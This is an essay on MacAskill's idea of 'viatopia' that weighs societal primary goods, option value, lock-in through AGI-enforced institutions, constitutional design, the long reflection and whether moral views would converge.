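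### Scientific knowledge and technology

A society that understands more can achieve more of what it wants, whether that is longer lives, closer contact with nature or better evidence about which animals can suffer. Technology also helps people whose goals sound anti-technological. For example, farmland is easier to return to wilderness if farmers can grow the same food on less land.

But some aims depend on things remaining impossible. A person who thinks parents should accept whatever children they happen to have may regret that anyone can choose a child's genes, even if the law lets her refuse to do so. Once most other parents choose their children's genes, refusing means something different and may put her children at a disadvantage.

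The larger danger is weapons. The Haber process, which turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia, supplies fertiliser that helps feed billions of people, but Germany also used it to make explosives in the First World War. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered by mail. They were interested in vaccines, but the same methods could help somebody make a weapon. As such techniques get cheaper, fewer people have to want a catastrophe for one to happen. Spreading this knowledge is also harder to reverse than a mistake in distributing wealth, because a society can't easily make people forget how to do something.

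MacAskill lists knowledge and capability as one good, which obscures the importance of the order in which a society develops technologies. A society could develop vaccines and ways of detecting outbreaks before it makes engineering viruses easy, or afterwards. It would end up with similar technology either way, but the second order is far more dangerous. Technology therefore helps a society whatever it aims at only if people can defend against new threats before those threats become widely available.

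### Avoiding war and wasteful competition

Suppose two rival states each raise their weapons spending from 2% of their income to 10%. If the balance of power hasn't changed, each has given up 8% of its income for nothing. An enforceable agreement would let each state spend that money on whatever it cared about, even if they cared about different things. The ability to coordinate is therefore one of the better candidates for a good that helps a society whatever it aims at. The only exceptions are people who value fighting for its own sake, or who expect to win and care more about the prize than the cost.

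People who can coordinate to keep the peace can usually coordinate for other purposes, including bad ones. After 1815 the great powers of Europe used congresses to manage their disputes, and they avoided a general war for decades. The same system helped them put down liberal revolts. Austria sent troops to Naples in 1821 to suppress rebels who wanted a constitution, and France sent an army to Spain in 1823.

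MacAskill lists the ability to avoid war and negative-sum competition, not coordination in general, so his wording leaves out most of this. That narrower ability is close to unconditionally useful, whatever a society aims at. But societies can't build it without building coordination more generally, so they would have to ask who takes part in the agreements and whether outsiders can challenge them.

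### Gains from trade

Trade lets people cooperate without sharing goals or judging which goals are worthwhile. For example, a monastery can sell beer to atheists and spend the money on prayer books. People with different moral views may also be able to trade on moral matters, each giving up something that matters less to them for something that matters more.

Trade can harm those outside the deal, though. Buyers and sellers of ivory both gain, but elephants are killed for it. Even trade that makes a country richer can ruin an industry within it. Rawls discusses workers whose industry can't prosper without tariffs. He thinks free trade can still be justified if it is desirable from the standpoint of equal citizens or the worst off, but he wants society to consider ways of reducing the losses.

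In his reply to Kymlicka, Kis describes a less visible drawback. He imagines a community where people with a surplus give to those who are short, and expect the same in return. One year, some members sell part of their surplus on the market. Each regards this as an exception and assumes that the gifts will continue. But so many do the same that people who run short have to borrow, and then they have no surplus to give later. Eventually the system of gifts collapses and everyone depends on the market, although nobody chose that outcome. Kis concludes that the success of markets doesn't show that people freely judged them to be better.

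MacAskill could reply that he lists only the *ability* to gain from trade, which a society could choose not to use. But in Kis's example, individuals have the ability and the community cannot stop them from using it. Trade passes the test if the parties don't push the costs onto others and if communities can limit what their members buy and sell. The second condition is controversial because a rule that protects the community also restricts members who would rather trade.

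### Very low catastrophic risk

Survival is the strongest of the five candidates. Monks, hedonists and socialists all need to be alive to pursue their aims or persuade others to share them. The exceptions are people who want humanity to end and people who think the future will contain more bad than good. The second group can't be dismissed as irrational, since MacAskill's own scale allows for futures where humanity survives but things are worse than extinction.

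Everyone else disagrees mostly about how to reduce the risk. A world government that watched every laboratory and home might prevent engineered pandemics, but it might also become a permanent tyranny. Someone who counts only deaths as catastrophes would say that this government lowered catastrophic risk, but someone who counts the permanent loss of freedom might say that it had replaced one catastrophe with another. So low risk passes as a goal, but that doesn't justify every method of achieving it.

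### Rich in all five and badly steered

The "common-sense utopia" that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe could have all five of these goods and still lose most of its potential value by mistreating digital minds, possibly without its people noticing.

An all-purpose good is useful for bad purposes too. Suppose a society uses each unit of its resources well with probability *q*, producing a value of 1, and otherwise uses it badly, producing a value of −*b*. The expected value of an extra unit is

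*q* − (1 − *q*)*b*

which is positive only if *q* is greater than *b*/(1 + *b*). If bad use means simple waste, *b* is 0 and extra resources help whenever there is any chance of using them well. If bad use does as much harm as good use does good, the society has to be right more than half the time. With *b* at 4, the low end of MacAskill's draft weighting for suffering, it has to be right more than 80% of the time. Extra resources look better than this last case implies if, as he expects, waste is more common than harm. But abundance and technology mainly increase the number of units, and they do little to raise *q*.

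The comparison with Rawls also shows that the five goods leave out basic liberties. Rawls puts these at the top of his list and doesn't let wealth make up for losing them. MacAskill mentions freedom of thought and free choice of occupation when he explains Rawls's idea, but neither has a counterpart among his societal goods. A prosperous dictatorship with good laboratories, profitable trade and peaceful neighbours could have all five, even if its citizens had no way to question how the ruler used them.

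MacAskill doesn't claim that these goods are sufficient. The Forethought essay separately lists conditions that help a society steer towards the best futures and away from dystopias, and the first is to keep a wide variety of futures possible.

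## Keeping options open and correcting mistakes

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom made an influential case for keeping options open. He argued that people may be confused about what is valuable and may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes. If so, it is very important that later generations can recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. He therefore wanted to ensure there will be a future humanity with great powers and a tendency to use them wisely. He defined an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development.

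In the Forethought essay on viatopia, MacAskill calls for open options and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn a viatopia's structures. He doesn't list the ability to notice and reverse errors, and keeping options open doesn't provide it. Under a dictator who hasn't made up his mind, many futures are still possible, but nobody else can correct him. Conversely, a country that has felled its forests and emptied its mines has lost some futures for good, but it may still correct mistakes quickly if it has a free press and regular elections.

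A society can also lose its open options and its ways of correcting mistakes. In March 1933, with Communist deputies in prison or in hiding, Germany's parliament used the Weimar constitution's own amendment procedure to pass the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament.

### Small losses that last forever

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, is largely about the word "drastic" in Bostrom's definition. Under Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, impartial altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi object that this ignores permanent losses that aren't drastic. In their example, a powerful world government would protect against engineered pandemics, cutting the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also permanently increase authoritarian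 control and reduce cultural diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time.

They split the effect of an action into two parts:

Change in expected value = (*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀)

Here *P* is the chance of surviving and *K* is the expected value of a surviving future, roughly as in *Better Futures*. The subscript 1 means taking the action, and 0 means doing nothing useful. If *K*₀ is 1 and bioterrorism is the only risk, the world government adds 0.01 through the first term and subtracts 0.05 through the second, yet it is still the better option under Maxipok.

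This verdict depends on the government being permanent. If it lasted for one century of a future lasting millions of years, the 5% loss would be negligible, and founding it would be the right choice. If there is a chance *q* that nobody can ever dismantle it, the expected loss is 0.05*q*, so the government is worth having if *q* is below 20%. The founders would therefore need to know how hard the government would be to dismantle.

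Maxipok would still be a good rule if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, because little could be gained except by moving from the bad cluster to the good one. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that futures divide this way, because groups with different values may each end up controlling part of space, and the total value would then depend on how much the better groups control. MacAskill and Assadi also think people should be very unsure that futures form two clusters, and averaging that view with others usually gives some probability to futures of intermediate value.

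Instead of Maxipok, they suggest a looser principle: "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur". The second half goes beyond keeping options open. If a permanent decision is coming anyway, people may do more good by improving it than by trying to postpone it.

### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the value of keeping options open when deciding whether to develop a natural area. They considered development that is irreversible and has uncertain future benefits. If people will know more later, leaving the land alone has extra value because they can use what they learn to decide whether to develop it.

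The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that people could turn into farmland. If they leave it standing for now, they can decide later whether to keep it. Keeping it is worth 320 if the forest contains something valuable, such as useful genetic information, and 60 if it doesn't. Farming it later is worth 140 in either case. If the two possibilities are equally likely, a promise to preserve the forest forever is worth the average of 320 and 60, which is 190. But people who wait until they know what the forest contains can keep it if it's valuable and farm it if it isn't, so waiting is worth the average of 320 and 140, which is 230.

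The difference of 40 is the option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it in a general form. If *A* and *B* are the uncertain benefits of two later choices, and E means the expected value, the option is worth

E[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*B*])

The first term is what people can expect if they learn the facts before choosing, and the second is what they can expect if they choose based on averages. Fisher shows that the difference is never negative, and that this holds even if people don't dislike risk. In the forest example, farming at once makes sense only if it is worth more than 230. A standard comparison that ignored the option would put the threshold at 190.

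The example also counts against promising to preserve the forest forever, because option value is a reason to delay irreversible choices, including those that protect something.

The argument works only if people will learn something relevant. According to the OECD chapter, they gain nothing by delaying if they can't resolve their ignorance. Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. But some knowledge comes only from trying things. A society unsure whether people would flourish in space might learn more from one settlement than from a century of discussion, so caution about irreversible steps shouldn't rule out small trials.

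Waiting can also have irreversible effects. Governments that postpone cutting emissions avoid spending money they can't recover, but the planet warms in the meantime. The size of option value is therefore an empirical question, and the few studies described in the OECD chapter suggest very different answers. For forests in Costa Rica, Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that option value mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, and estimated that giving up the chance to learn for another year reduced what people would pay for the cleanup by more than 75%.

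Viatopia involves a deeper uncertainty, since people don't know what they should be aiming for. In the closest economic model, from Kreps's *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), people choose a menu now and a single item from it later. Someone who knows she will order fish has no reason to prefer a menu of fish and lamb to a menu of fish alone. But someone who prefers the longer menu to either item alone, and whose choices meet some further conditions, behaves as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. She values a menu by imagining each taste she might have, finding the best item for that taste, and adding up the values of those items.

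This describes a preference for flexibility without assuming that she knows what she will want. However, a change in taste isn't always an improvement. If propaganda changes what people want, the new wants still count in Kreps's formula as reasons to keep the options that satisfy them on the menu. MacAskill needs the stronger claim that people's later choices will be better.

### Choosing between two aims

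Suppose a society gives 60% credence to one aim and 40% to another, and can't pursue both. Pursuing the right aim is worth 1 and pursuing the wrong one is worth 0. Committing now to the more likely aim has an expected value of 0.6. If waiting raises the chance of choosing correctly to 80% but loses 0.05 in value, its expected value is 0.75, so the society should wait.

Now add a chance *h* that some group seizes control during the wait and makes the future worth nothing. The society pays the cost of waiting either way, so waiting is worth

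0.8(1 − *h*) − 0.05

This is more than 0.6 only if *h* is below 18.75%. If capture is as bad as success is good, scoring −1 instead of 0, waiting is better only if *h* is below about 8.3%.

These thresholds apply if committing now would remove the danger. If the society faced the same chance of capture either way, committing would be worth only 0.6(1 − *h*), and waiting would be better for any *h* below 75%. So the case for a quick decision depends on how much riskier it is to wait, and a high risk isn't enough by itself.

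The ability to correct mistakes can partly replace waiting. Suppose the society commits now, but has a chance *n* of noticing if it chose the wrong aim and, having noticed, a chance *r* of being able to switch. If switching is free and a late start loses nothing, committing is worth

0.6 + 0.4*nr*

This equals the original 0.75 if the society notices half its errors and can reverse three-quarters of those. But *n* and *r* multiply, so the society needs to be able both to notice errors and to reverse them. If it notices 90% of its errors but can reverse only 10% of those, it gets 0.636. Universities and a free press mostly raise *n*, while elections, courts and spare resources mostly raise *r*.

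Neither number has to be 0 or 1. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility is a matter of degree, and that it depends both on whether an effect would fade by itself and on whether people could undo it if they tried. Past societies could count on some effects fading, because rulers died and empires fell apart.

### How a choice could become permanent

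In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that history may eventually settle, even though it has always been in flux. He compares it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot. He tries to identify what has kept history in flux, and finds that advanced technology could remove most of those causes.

MacAskill takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. A feature of society becomes locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about its long-run form before then and much less afterwards. The feature can still change after that. If either the United States or China could come to dominate the world, the winner's government might change many times, but its victory could still shape everything that follows. MacAskill prefers this definition to one that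 describes lock-in as a state nobody can leave, because powerful people may be able to change a society but never want to. A future can therefore be possible in principle and still have almost no chance of happening, and such futures shouldn't count for much when people assess how open a society is.

Death is one of the things that has limited people's control of the future. Rulers can't choose exactly what their successors will want, and they can't rely on anyone to enforce their wishes faithfully for a thousand years. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, might remove this limit. A dominant state could train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, and put it in charge of the police and army. The state could keep copies in many places and occasionally reload the original to check whether the working versions had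 drifted from their goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever the US Supreme Court has to interpret the constitution. Two rival states could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify the other's machines.

This would prevent drift, but it wouldn't correct an error in the original. If the designers misunderstood their constitution, or the AGI learned a slightly different goal from the one they intended, every check against the stored copy would confirm the mistake. The proposal also assumes that people can reliably give an AGI the goals they intend, which they can't yet do.

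Rulers might also avoid dying. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Medicine that stopped ageing could have a similar but milder effect. Even mortal rulers could design their successors, since most new minds will probably be AIs whose preferences somebody chooses. MacAskill thinks a dictatorship of this kind might not need to spy on its citizens, because it could create citizens who sincerely support it. A democracy could do something similar with better intentions. If moral progress partly depends on new generations growing up less attached to old views, parents and companies that build today's morality into every new mind would end it.

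People may eventually be able to edit their own beliefs as well. A religious zealot could choose to become so certain of his faith that no evidence would ever change his mind. MacAskill expects social pressure to push ordinary people to do the same, for example by making their disgust at racist or communist views unshakeable. This is worrying even when the fixed belief is right, because people who can't reconsider a belief may also be unable to notice when they are applying it badly.

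Outside shocks such as inventions, droughts, plagues and invasions have also brought down governments that seemed secure. A society that had already discovered nearly everything would face almost no new inventions, and superintelligent planners could foresee most natural disasters. A world government would have no foreign rivals to invade it. If many states survived but defence became much easier than attack, none could conquer the others, and today's borders might last indefinitely.

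Space makes this last possibility more important. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances to reach a defended star system, so the first group to settle one might keep it forever. If groups own whatever they settle first, the most powerful groups at the time will get most of the universe, and an auction would favour whoever is richest. MacAskill thinks the race to settle space could start soon after AGI, since a few minutes or hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to send small probes to every star in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies within reach.

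He guesses that about a third of the expected variance in the future's value will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. Each mechanism is speculative. Planners who can predict droughts might still fail to predict each other's actions, and nobody knows whether defence will be easier than attack in interstellar conflict. But his case for keeping options open doesn't depend on every mechanism working, and it is weaker only to the extent that he is wrong about most of them.

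### Lock-in escape velocity

People who could never seize permanent control in one step may still gain it gradually. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably hold power for ten years. They use those years to secure their power for another twenty, and those twenty to secure it for another forty. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*.

Ten such periods would add up to 10,230 years. If the leaders have a 10% chance of failing in each period, they have only a 35% chance of lasting that long, and if the process continues they will almost certainly lose power eventually. If their chance of failure instead halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. To keep power permanently, they need each period in office to make the next one safer.

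Control can also deepen without anyone having a long-term plan. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes a group that at first only secures its hold on power, and later starts locking in particular laws and values. The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has built the machines that would make a regime permanent, so a society that waits for those machines before worrying about lock-in may act too late.

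Good intentions might not prevent this either. Whatever people value, they can protect it better if they stay in power, and MacAskill grants that it might seem "morally reckless" for them not to lock in their values. A liberal government that leaves everything open risks fascists winning one day. So people who want to keep options open have to make something hard to change, to stop others from closing those options.

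### Fixing the method and leaving the results open

Constitutions are the usual answer, since they can make a procedure hard to change while letting people use it to change almost everything else. Much depends on the details, as the United States shows. Congress called the Constitutional Convention of 1787 to revise the Articles of Confederation, which were almost impossible to amend because all thirteen states had to agree. The delegates ignored that rule and wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine states had ratified it.

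Their own procedure was easier to use. Two-thirds of each house of Congress can propose an amendment, and three-quarters of the states can ratify it. This was a good method for correcting errors, but the delegates also prohibited any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves, which protected a terrible error from correction for twenty years.

MacAskill gives the American founders as a possible case of very long-lasting influence. They helped liberal values survive and spread for over two centuries, and if the United States builds superintelligence first and bases AGI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders will have shaped the far future. But an AGI faithfully enforcing the Articles of Confederation in 1787 would have stopped the founders from replacing them with the Constitution. People enforce rules imperfectly, which sometimes lets a society escape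 bad ones. A society with perfect enforcement would need a far better amendment procedure than any country has had to rely on.

Most constitutions don't last long enough to shape a distant future. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) collected data on 792 constitutional systems in independent states from 1789 to 2006. They estimated that more than half of constitutions last less than twenty years. Countries had replaced 518 of the systems and formally suspended 82, leaving 192 in force.

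The authors attribute most of these deaths to leaders who want more power than the constitution allows, especially during wars and other crises. Such a leader can amend the constitution, get a favourable interpretation of it, or discard it. Leaders are more likely to keep and amend a constitution that is easy to change, and the study found that constitutions with flexible amendment procedures tend to last longer. In their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), they name flexibility as one of three design features that help a constitution last, along with specificity and inclusion. Ginsburg and Melton also consider flexibility the main reason Norway's 1814 constitution has survived. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), they found that only 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever enacted had lasted 100 years.

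Amendment also preserves more of a constitution than replacement does. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 attributes and found a correlation of 0.98 between the texts before and after a year of amendments, but only 0.53 between a replacement and its predecessor. This suggests a society can make frequent small corrections and keep most of what it has.

But the research is about how long constitutions last, and a constitution can remain in force after the freedom it was meant to protect is gone, or without ever having protected any. Chile's 1980 constitution served Pinochet's dictatorship and then, heavily amended, a democracy. The Dominican Republic had written 29 constitutions since 1844, and the study describes its government as authoritarian throughout. The evidence is also correlational. Countries with calm politics may find it easier both to agree on amendments and to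 keep their constitutions, and political habits affect how often a country uses its amendment rules. The study also acknowledges that flexibility carries a risk, because leaders who know they can easily rewrite the limits on their power may be more willing to overstep them.

Weimar had roughly this problem, and West Germany's founders responded to it in their 1949 constitution, the Basic Law. Parliament can amend most of it with two-thirds majorities in both chambers, but no amendment may abolish democracy, the rule of law or the protection of human dignity. This limited ban seems a reasonable compromise, because it makes very little permanent, and what it does protect mostly helps people notice and correct errors elsewhere. The founders still had to rely on their own judgement about which principles nobody should be able to vote away.

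### Objections to openness

People who want as many options as possible have to explain why options such as slavery shouldn't be removed. Kreps assumes that a menu of options is at least as good as any shorter menu drawn from it, but this seems wrong for anyone who expects to be tempted. Odysseus, for example, told his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without being free to go to them. The assumption is even less plausible for a society, because one person can take an option, such as making a deadly virus, that everyone else would reject.

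So the number of possible futures is a poor measure of how open a society should be. Later generations can usually lift a legal ban, but they can't undo some of the acts it might prohibit. For example, a ban on claiming other star systems could end next year, but nobody may be able to take back a system once a group has settled and fortified it. This gives even someone who cares a lot about keeping options open a reason to accept reversible bans on irreversible acts, though it doesn't justify making the bans permanent.

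Some good outcomes also require people to give up options. For example, rival states can escape an arms race only if each gives up the option of rearming in secret. A society that stayed flexible by refusing every binding commitment would lose the benefits that depend on trust.

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* warns that waiting can gradually reduce the benefits of acting and can mean missing an important opportunity. For the longest-run decisions, the physical loss from waiting looks tiny. Ord has estimated that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year, so a thousand-year delay would lose about one part in five million. People alive now could lose much more, since many of them would die before the benefits arrived. Also, if a society puts off deciding how to share out space, its least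 patient member may make the decision first.

One reader of the Forethought essay wanted society never to settle on a final answer, and called this a viatopia "all the way down". The reader worried that a viatopia might otherwise adopt a grand vision that seemed excellent but was narrow, and that its members would be too limited to notice. This concern is reasonable, because people who have just finished a long period of reflection might be unusually confident and hard to correct.

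But waiting forever would be a bad way to deal with it, because people usually learn less from each further delay. The society that has waited once has an 80% chance of choosing the right aim. If another delay lost 0.05 in value and raised that chance to only 85%, the society would gain nothing even without any risk of capture, and any such risk would make the delay a mistake.

The proposal is more attractive if people act on their best current answer and keep the ability to revise it. That would work well for laws, schools and most uses of wealth, but less well for irreversible decisions, such as which minds to create in vast numbers or who gets which galaxies. A society must eventually make those decisions or accept an outcome nobody chose, and it can only try to be wiser by then. In the worked example, the whole benefit of waiting comes from the rise from 60% to 80%, which assumes that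 people would use the time to think and that thinking would bring them closer to the right answer.

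## Reflection and whether better arguments would win

The best-known plan for using such a wait is the long reflection. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides humanity's future into three stages. People first reach existential security, where the risk of a permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. They then spend a long time reflecting on what is worth aiming for, and finally try to achieve humanity's potential, for instance by settling space. For the length of the reflection, Ord suggested centuries or more, Greaves and colleagues (2019) perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill, in a 2018 interview, perhaps a million.

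By *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill was treating the long reflection as an ideal to approximate, and he no longer thinks it has to be long. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* illustrates the speed he has in mind. If AI were cheap enough, each person could run billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years of thought from a different starting point.

The fast version changes when the reflection happens as well as how long it takes. In an online exchange in 2026, Ord said that he had always pictured the reflection happening before anyone builds superintelligence, and thought MacAskill had too. People don't have to take the risk of building it, and they could think with safer tools such as theorem provers. In the fast version, people must take that risk to get superintelligent help with their reflection, whereas the slow version would let them think about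 the risk first. MacAskill's fast version fits better with a world where companies are already racing to build superintelligence, but it needs trustworthy AI before the reflection can begin.

### A pause strong enough to hold

In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson objected to the slow version. Many people's small choices push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Stopping all such change for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks a body that could do it would deserve the name "world government". People who grew up in a static world of moral debate might also come to see it as ideal. If ending the debate required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it, perhaps forever.

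Ord replies that this is a straw man. He and MacAskill want to delay only radical steps, such as superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people know that the risk is low or can't be avoided. Other technological development could continue. This also partly answers *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a forum post which warns that restricting physical progress could damage people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. In the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one participant suggested restricting only changes that nobody could reverse even in principle. Hanson answered that, at a high enough cost, people might be able to reverse anything short of extinction, so the test has to take the cost of reversal into account.

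Ord's narrower proposal avoids most of the objection, but someone would still have to stop every state and company from building superintelligence for as long as the reflection lasts. A treaty among the few countries able to make advanced chips might manage this for a while, and calling that "world government" would be an exaggeration. A ban gets harder to enforce as people expect to gain more from what it forbids. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a cure for ageing would change society irreversibly, yet nobody could realistically forbid it for a thousand years while philosophers decided whether it was wise.

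Hanson worries that the reflection might never end. How likely this is depends more on attitudes than on voting rules. Suppose ten blocs must all agree to end it, and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing in any century. All ten agree in about 11% of centuries, so the reflection lasts about nine centuries on average. If people get used to the arrangement and each bloc's chance drops to 50%, the average rises to about a thousand centuries. Majority voting would end the reflection sooner, but it would also let an impatient majority stop a debate it was losing.

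Hanson said in the same discussion that he would prefer even an unconstrained "Age of Em", a future economy run by competing emulations of human brains, to eternal reflection. He also wasn't confident that the limits people chose after reflecting would make that future any better. This second doubt applies to fast reflection too, and it matters more for viatopia.

### Widespread, accurate and motivating

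In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would come to agree on a mostly-great future if conditions were reasonably good. The agreement would have to be widespread enough that most people with power share it, and it would have to be accurate and motivate people to act.

They have in mind the motivation to do whatever is best. A woman who gives to the poor because she cares about the poor might carry on even if she learned that something else mattered more. A woman who gives because she wants to do whatever is best would switch, and only she will follow an argument to a conclusion she didn't expect.

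A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is good and coming to want it. One reason for optimism is that people already agree about a lot, such as the value of health, wealth and autonomy. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, like the societal primary goods on MacAskill's list, so agreement about them is little evidence that people share final values. The agreement may break down once technology lets people pursue their final values directly. People disagree, for example, about a future full of machines in constant bliss. Some agreement comes from pressure. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

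Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may not be. The comparison assumes that they aren't heading for the same place. If both are climbing the same mountain, more walking brings them together. So the comparison shows that agreement today is weak evidence of agreement later, but it leaves open whether further reflection would lead people to the same views.

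Past moral progress is also weak evidence that better arguments would win. Much of it happened because mistreated people protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens can't do this, and humans slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Future companies could also design digital minds that never complain.

Convergence could fail because people don't want to reflect. Better advisers don't help people who never ask whether their outlook is wrong, and politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook and ask only how to put it into practice. A man choosing a birthday present for his partner may suspect that years of ethical reflection would lead him to spend the money on strangers, but he buys the present anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that many people would find their own fully reflective selves undesirably alien.

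Other people will reflect sincerely from bad starting intuitions. Reasoning can remove contradictions and factual mistakes, but a person can hold terrible values consistently. Where people end up also depends on how their reflection proceeds. One participant in the exchange with Ord pointed out that everything people learn affects how they understand what they learn next, so two slightly different versions of the same reflection might end in strong disagreement.

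Some people will reflect only within limits that protect a belief they started with, such as a religious doctrine. Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry about ideas so catchy that most people who consider them adopt them, and that then discourage any further change. MacAskill expects that people will be able to edit their own minds, so they could protect their beliefs permanently.

Finally, people may agree with an argument but not act on it. Wealth could help, because someone who already has everything they want for themselves might spend the rest on others, even if they care about others only a little. But billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, which is around 6% of the $800 billion they would earn from a 5% return on their roughly $16 trillion. Some selfish desires also have no limit, such as wanting more galaxies than a rival. The authors treat the billionaire figure as weak evidence,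 which seems right, since future wealth would be far greater and much harder to spend on oneself.

These failures compound. Suppose 60% of people with power are willing to reflect, half of those reach the right view, and half of those act on it. Then only 15% of people with power do what is best. A minority of that size might still be able to get most of what it wants by trading with everyone else, but that is a separate question.

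### With and without moral facts

The odds also depend on whether morality is objective. If moral realists are right that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, humans, aliens and AIs might all discover the same moral truths. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the true view to seem very strange to most people and to require things they don't want. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people to act on it, they may avoid finding out what is true, just as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. If it doesn't, a whole society could learn the truth and ignore it.

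The paper looks most closely at one anti-realist view, subjectivism, on which the right outcome for each person is roughly the one they would want after reflecting in a way they endorse. Morality then requires little that people wouldn't want anyway, but nothing makes different people's views converge. Two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best, and on which brains or machines produce them most efficiently. The paper compares such agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

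The argument against convergence under subjectivism relies on the narrow target described earlier. If nearly-right futures were nearly as good, the two utilitarians' differences would matter little. The argument under realism relies on the truth being alien. This has some historical support, since most ancient slave owners would have found the idea that slavery is always wrong bizarre. Yet their distant descendants came to believe it and abolished slavery, so a view that seems alien now can still motivate people after enough generations.

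That is a point in favour of Ord's slow version. Viatopia notes that an argument that would convince someone after millions of years of thought may not convince them in an afternoon, and gives the example of explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest. A simulation that finishes in a week might tell people what they would eventually believe, but they would not believe it yet.

MacAskill used to think that if humanity survived, the future would have less than 1% of the value it could have. The arguments in this essay, including those about trade, raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after more analysis he settled on 5–10%.

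### Wei Dai's doubts

MacAskill's list of features for a viatopia includes cultivating people's ability and motivation to reflect, and structuring debate so that better arguments win over time. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about philosophy and AI, objected to both in a January 2026 comment on the Forethought essay. Dai argues that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so anyone who designs a debate to reward good ones has to take a side. Dai also thinks that the vast majority of people lack both the raw mental capacity and a reasonable philosophical tradition to reflect well, and that AI may make this worse or not help enough. Dai's last objection is that moral views are largely a way of competing for status, which hardly anyone discusses because admitting it lowers a person's status.

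Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, gives a longer list of flaws. Humans have no workable moral theory, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. Flattery and plausible-sounding arguments easily mislead them. Dai therefore wants a long process of correction before anyone builds superintelligence, but admits that this process may fail. Dai's main reason for hope is that humans seem to have made progress on these problems over a very long time, though Dai finds it mysterious how they did so.

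Ord largely agreed, and he sees the correction and the reflection as parts of the same process. He thinks people will probably succeed if they remove the traps and allow enough time, ideally thousands of years. He still wants to deal with urgent dangers first and reflect afterwards. Dai thinks humanity can't be secure until it has mostly corrected itself, because flawed people could derail the reflection or stop it early out of overconfidence. Dai seems right, since a society that had eliminated engineered pandemics but still overrated its own wisdom would still face a serious threat to its reflection. In practice, though, people can work on urgent dangers and on correcting themselves at the same time.

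The point about status has less force in some fields than in others. Scientists compete for status too, but the competition helps them find things out, because experiments can show that even a famous scientist is wrong. Moral philosophy has no such experiments, so it is easier to gain status there by pleasing an audience.

Dai thinks a solution would need at least a breakthrough in metaphilosophy (the study of how to do philosophy) so convincing that everyone eventually accepts it. That would settle which arguments are better, and if AIs could apply the new method, people's limited capacity would matter less. But people would have to judge the new method with the methods they already have, and they might accept its results without acting on them.

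In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at Forethought who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, describes a way to break this circle and credits it to Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would then test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in areas like mathematics and forecasting, and ask the best performers about ethics. The test wouldn't depend on anyone's moral opinions. But Adelstein admits that success on checkable questions may not carry over to ethics, where finding the right answer could depend on starting with the right intuitions. Two AIs could forecast equally well and still disagree about whether it is good to create extra happy people.

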